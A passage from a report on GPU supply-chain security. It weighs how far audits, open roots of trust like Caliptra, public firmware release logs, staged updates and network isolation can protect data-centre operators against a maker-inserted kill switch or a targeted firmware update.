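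Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, explain the process from a reviewer's side. The first of three levels covers flaws in one component, the second covers flaws in how components trust one another, and the third covers physical attacks. In recent third-level work, reviewers disturbed a device's main chip to see whether it would skip the signature checks at start-up, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

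Reviews have no pass or fail result. The maker decides whether to publish the short report, although the reviewer can refuse to issue one if the maker has withheld too much. Each new firmware release needs a follow-up review focused on the changes. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a companion standard from January 2026 that sets out which security features a device should have.

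AMD was one of the first participants in OCP-SAFE and tried out a short report on its MI300X GPUs, according to *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023). The Open Compute Project's launch announcement also named Intel and the memory maker SK Hynix, but not Nvidia. Nvidia has had other outside checks. Its H100 passed level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptography, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. That is evidence of sound encryption, but the standard does not involve a search for kill switches.

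These reviews are more useful to a customer who fears criminals than to one who fears the maker. Reviewers work from documents, source code and experts that the maker provides, and they mostly look for mistakes. A review also covers only one product, so it gives little reassurance about other editions. AMI completed a review of MegaRAC's Community Edition in late 2024, a few months before Eclypsium disclosed the MegaRAC login flaw.

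#### Open roots of trust

Caliptra, the open root of trust that Nvidia helped found, removes some of this dependence. Anyone can read its circuit design, permanent start-up code and firmware, and CHIPS Alliance (2025), the group that hosts the project, reports that all three have been through a S.A.F.E. audit. Such a design would make it much harder to hide a secret function in the part of the chip that checks everything else.

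Caliptra is one block in a much larger chip. It can measure the GSP's firmware and report its hash accurately, but it can't detect a kill switch in it. A customer also has to trust that the factory built the published circuit. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start from Nvidia's own FSP, and Baker and colleagues still list adopting well-vetted open security designs in leading AI chips as work to be done.

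Ansari argues that hardware for monitoring AI agreements should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, because preventing all tampering is unrealistic. The same aim makes sense for customers who are worried about a GPU maker.

#### Public release logs

A public log of firmware releases would make it hard to send one customer a special version. The maker would enter the hash of every release in a list that anyone can copy and nobody can edit without being noticed. The GPU, or the operator's update system, would then refuse any file whose hash is not on the list. Web browsers already use similar logs to catch false website certificates.

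The log combines its hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole list. So proving that one release is among a million entries takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Customers in different countries also need to compare the final hash, in case the maker shows them different lists.

Nvidia publishes reference values for its GPU firmware, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of its network devices and its NVLink 6 switch. These values help a customer recognise an official release, but they are not a log, because an outsider cannot tell whether Nvidia has signed other versions that it never listed.

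A log would be particularly useful against secret legal orders. A company forbidden to discuss an order for a targeted update would still have to enter the update in the public log, where customers might ask what it was for. But a government could instead ask for a function in the version that everyone receives, with a trigger that works only on certain serial numbers, and the log would show nothing unusual.

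#### Approval and isolation

If each update needs the operator's approval, the maker cannot choose when new code arrives. The operator could install a release on 5% of its GPUs, watch them for a month and then update the rest. This limits the damage from a function that acts soon after installation, but a patient attacker would wait longer than a month. The operator also leaves known flaws unpatched on the other 95% during the trial.

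Isolation can block functions already on the chip if they need a signal from outside. Britain relied on it heavily for Huawei's equipment, and the HCSEC Oversight Board credited the operators' network controls with making the equipment's many flaws harder to exploit. For GPU servers, these controls have to cover the management controllers, which NVIDIA warns often run outside normal security monitoring. An intruder there can be difficult or even impossible to detect.

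Operators can seal off a cluster that trains models on data they have already collected, but not one that answers questions from the public. Each question brings in outside data, and the GSP has access to everything in the GPU's memory. In principle, a stranger could send a trigger in an ordinary question, since a 64-bit trigger is only as long as eight letters of text. The designer would have to allow for software converting the text into other numbers before the GPU receives it. An operator that could not tolerate a shutdown would need some spare capacity on another maker's chips.
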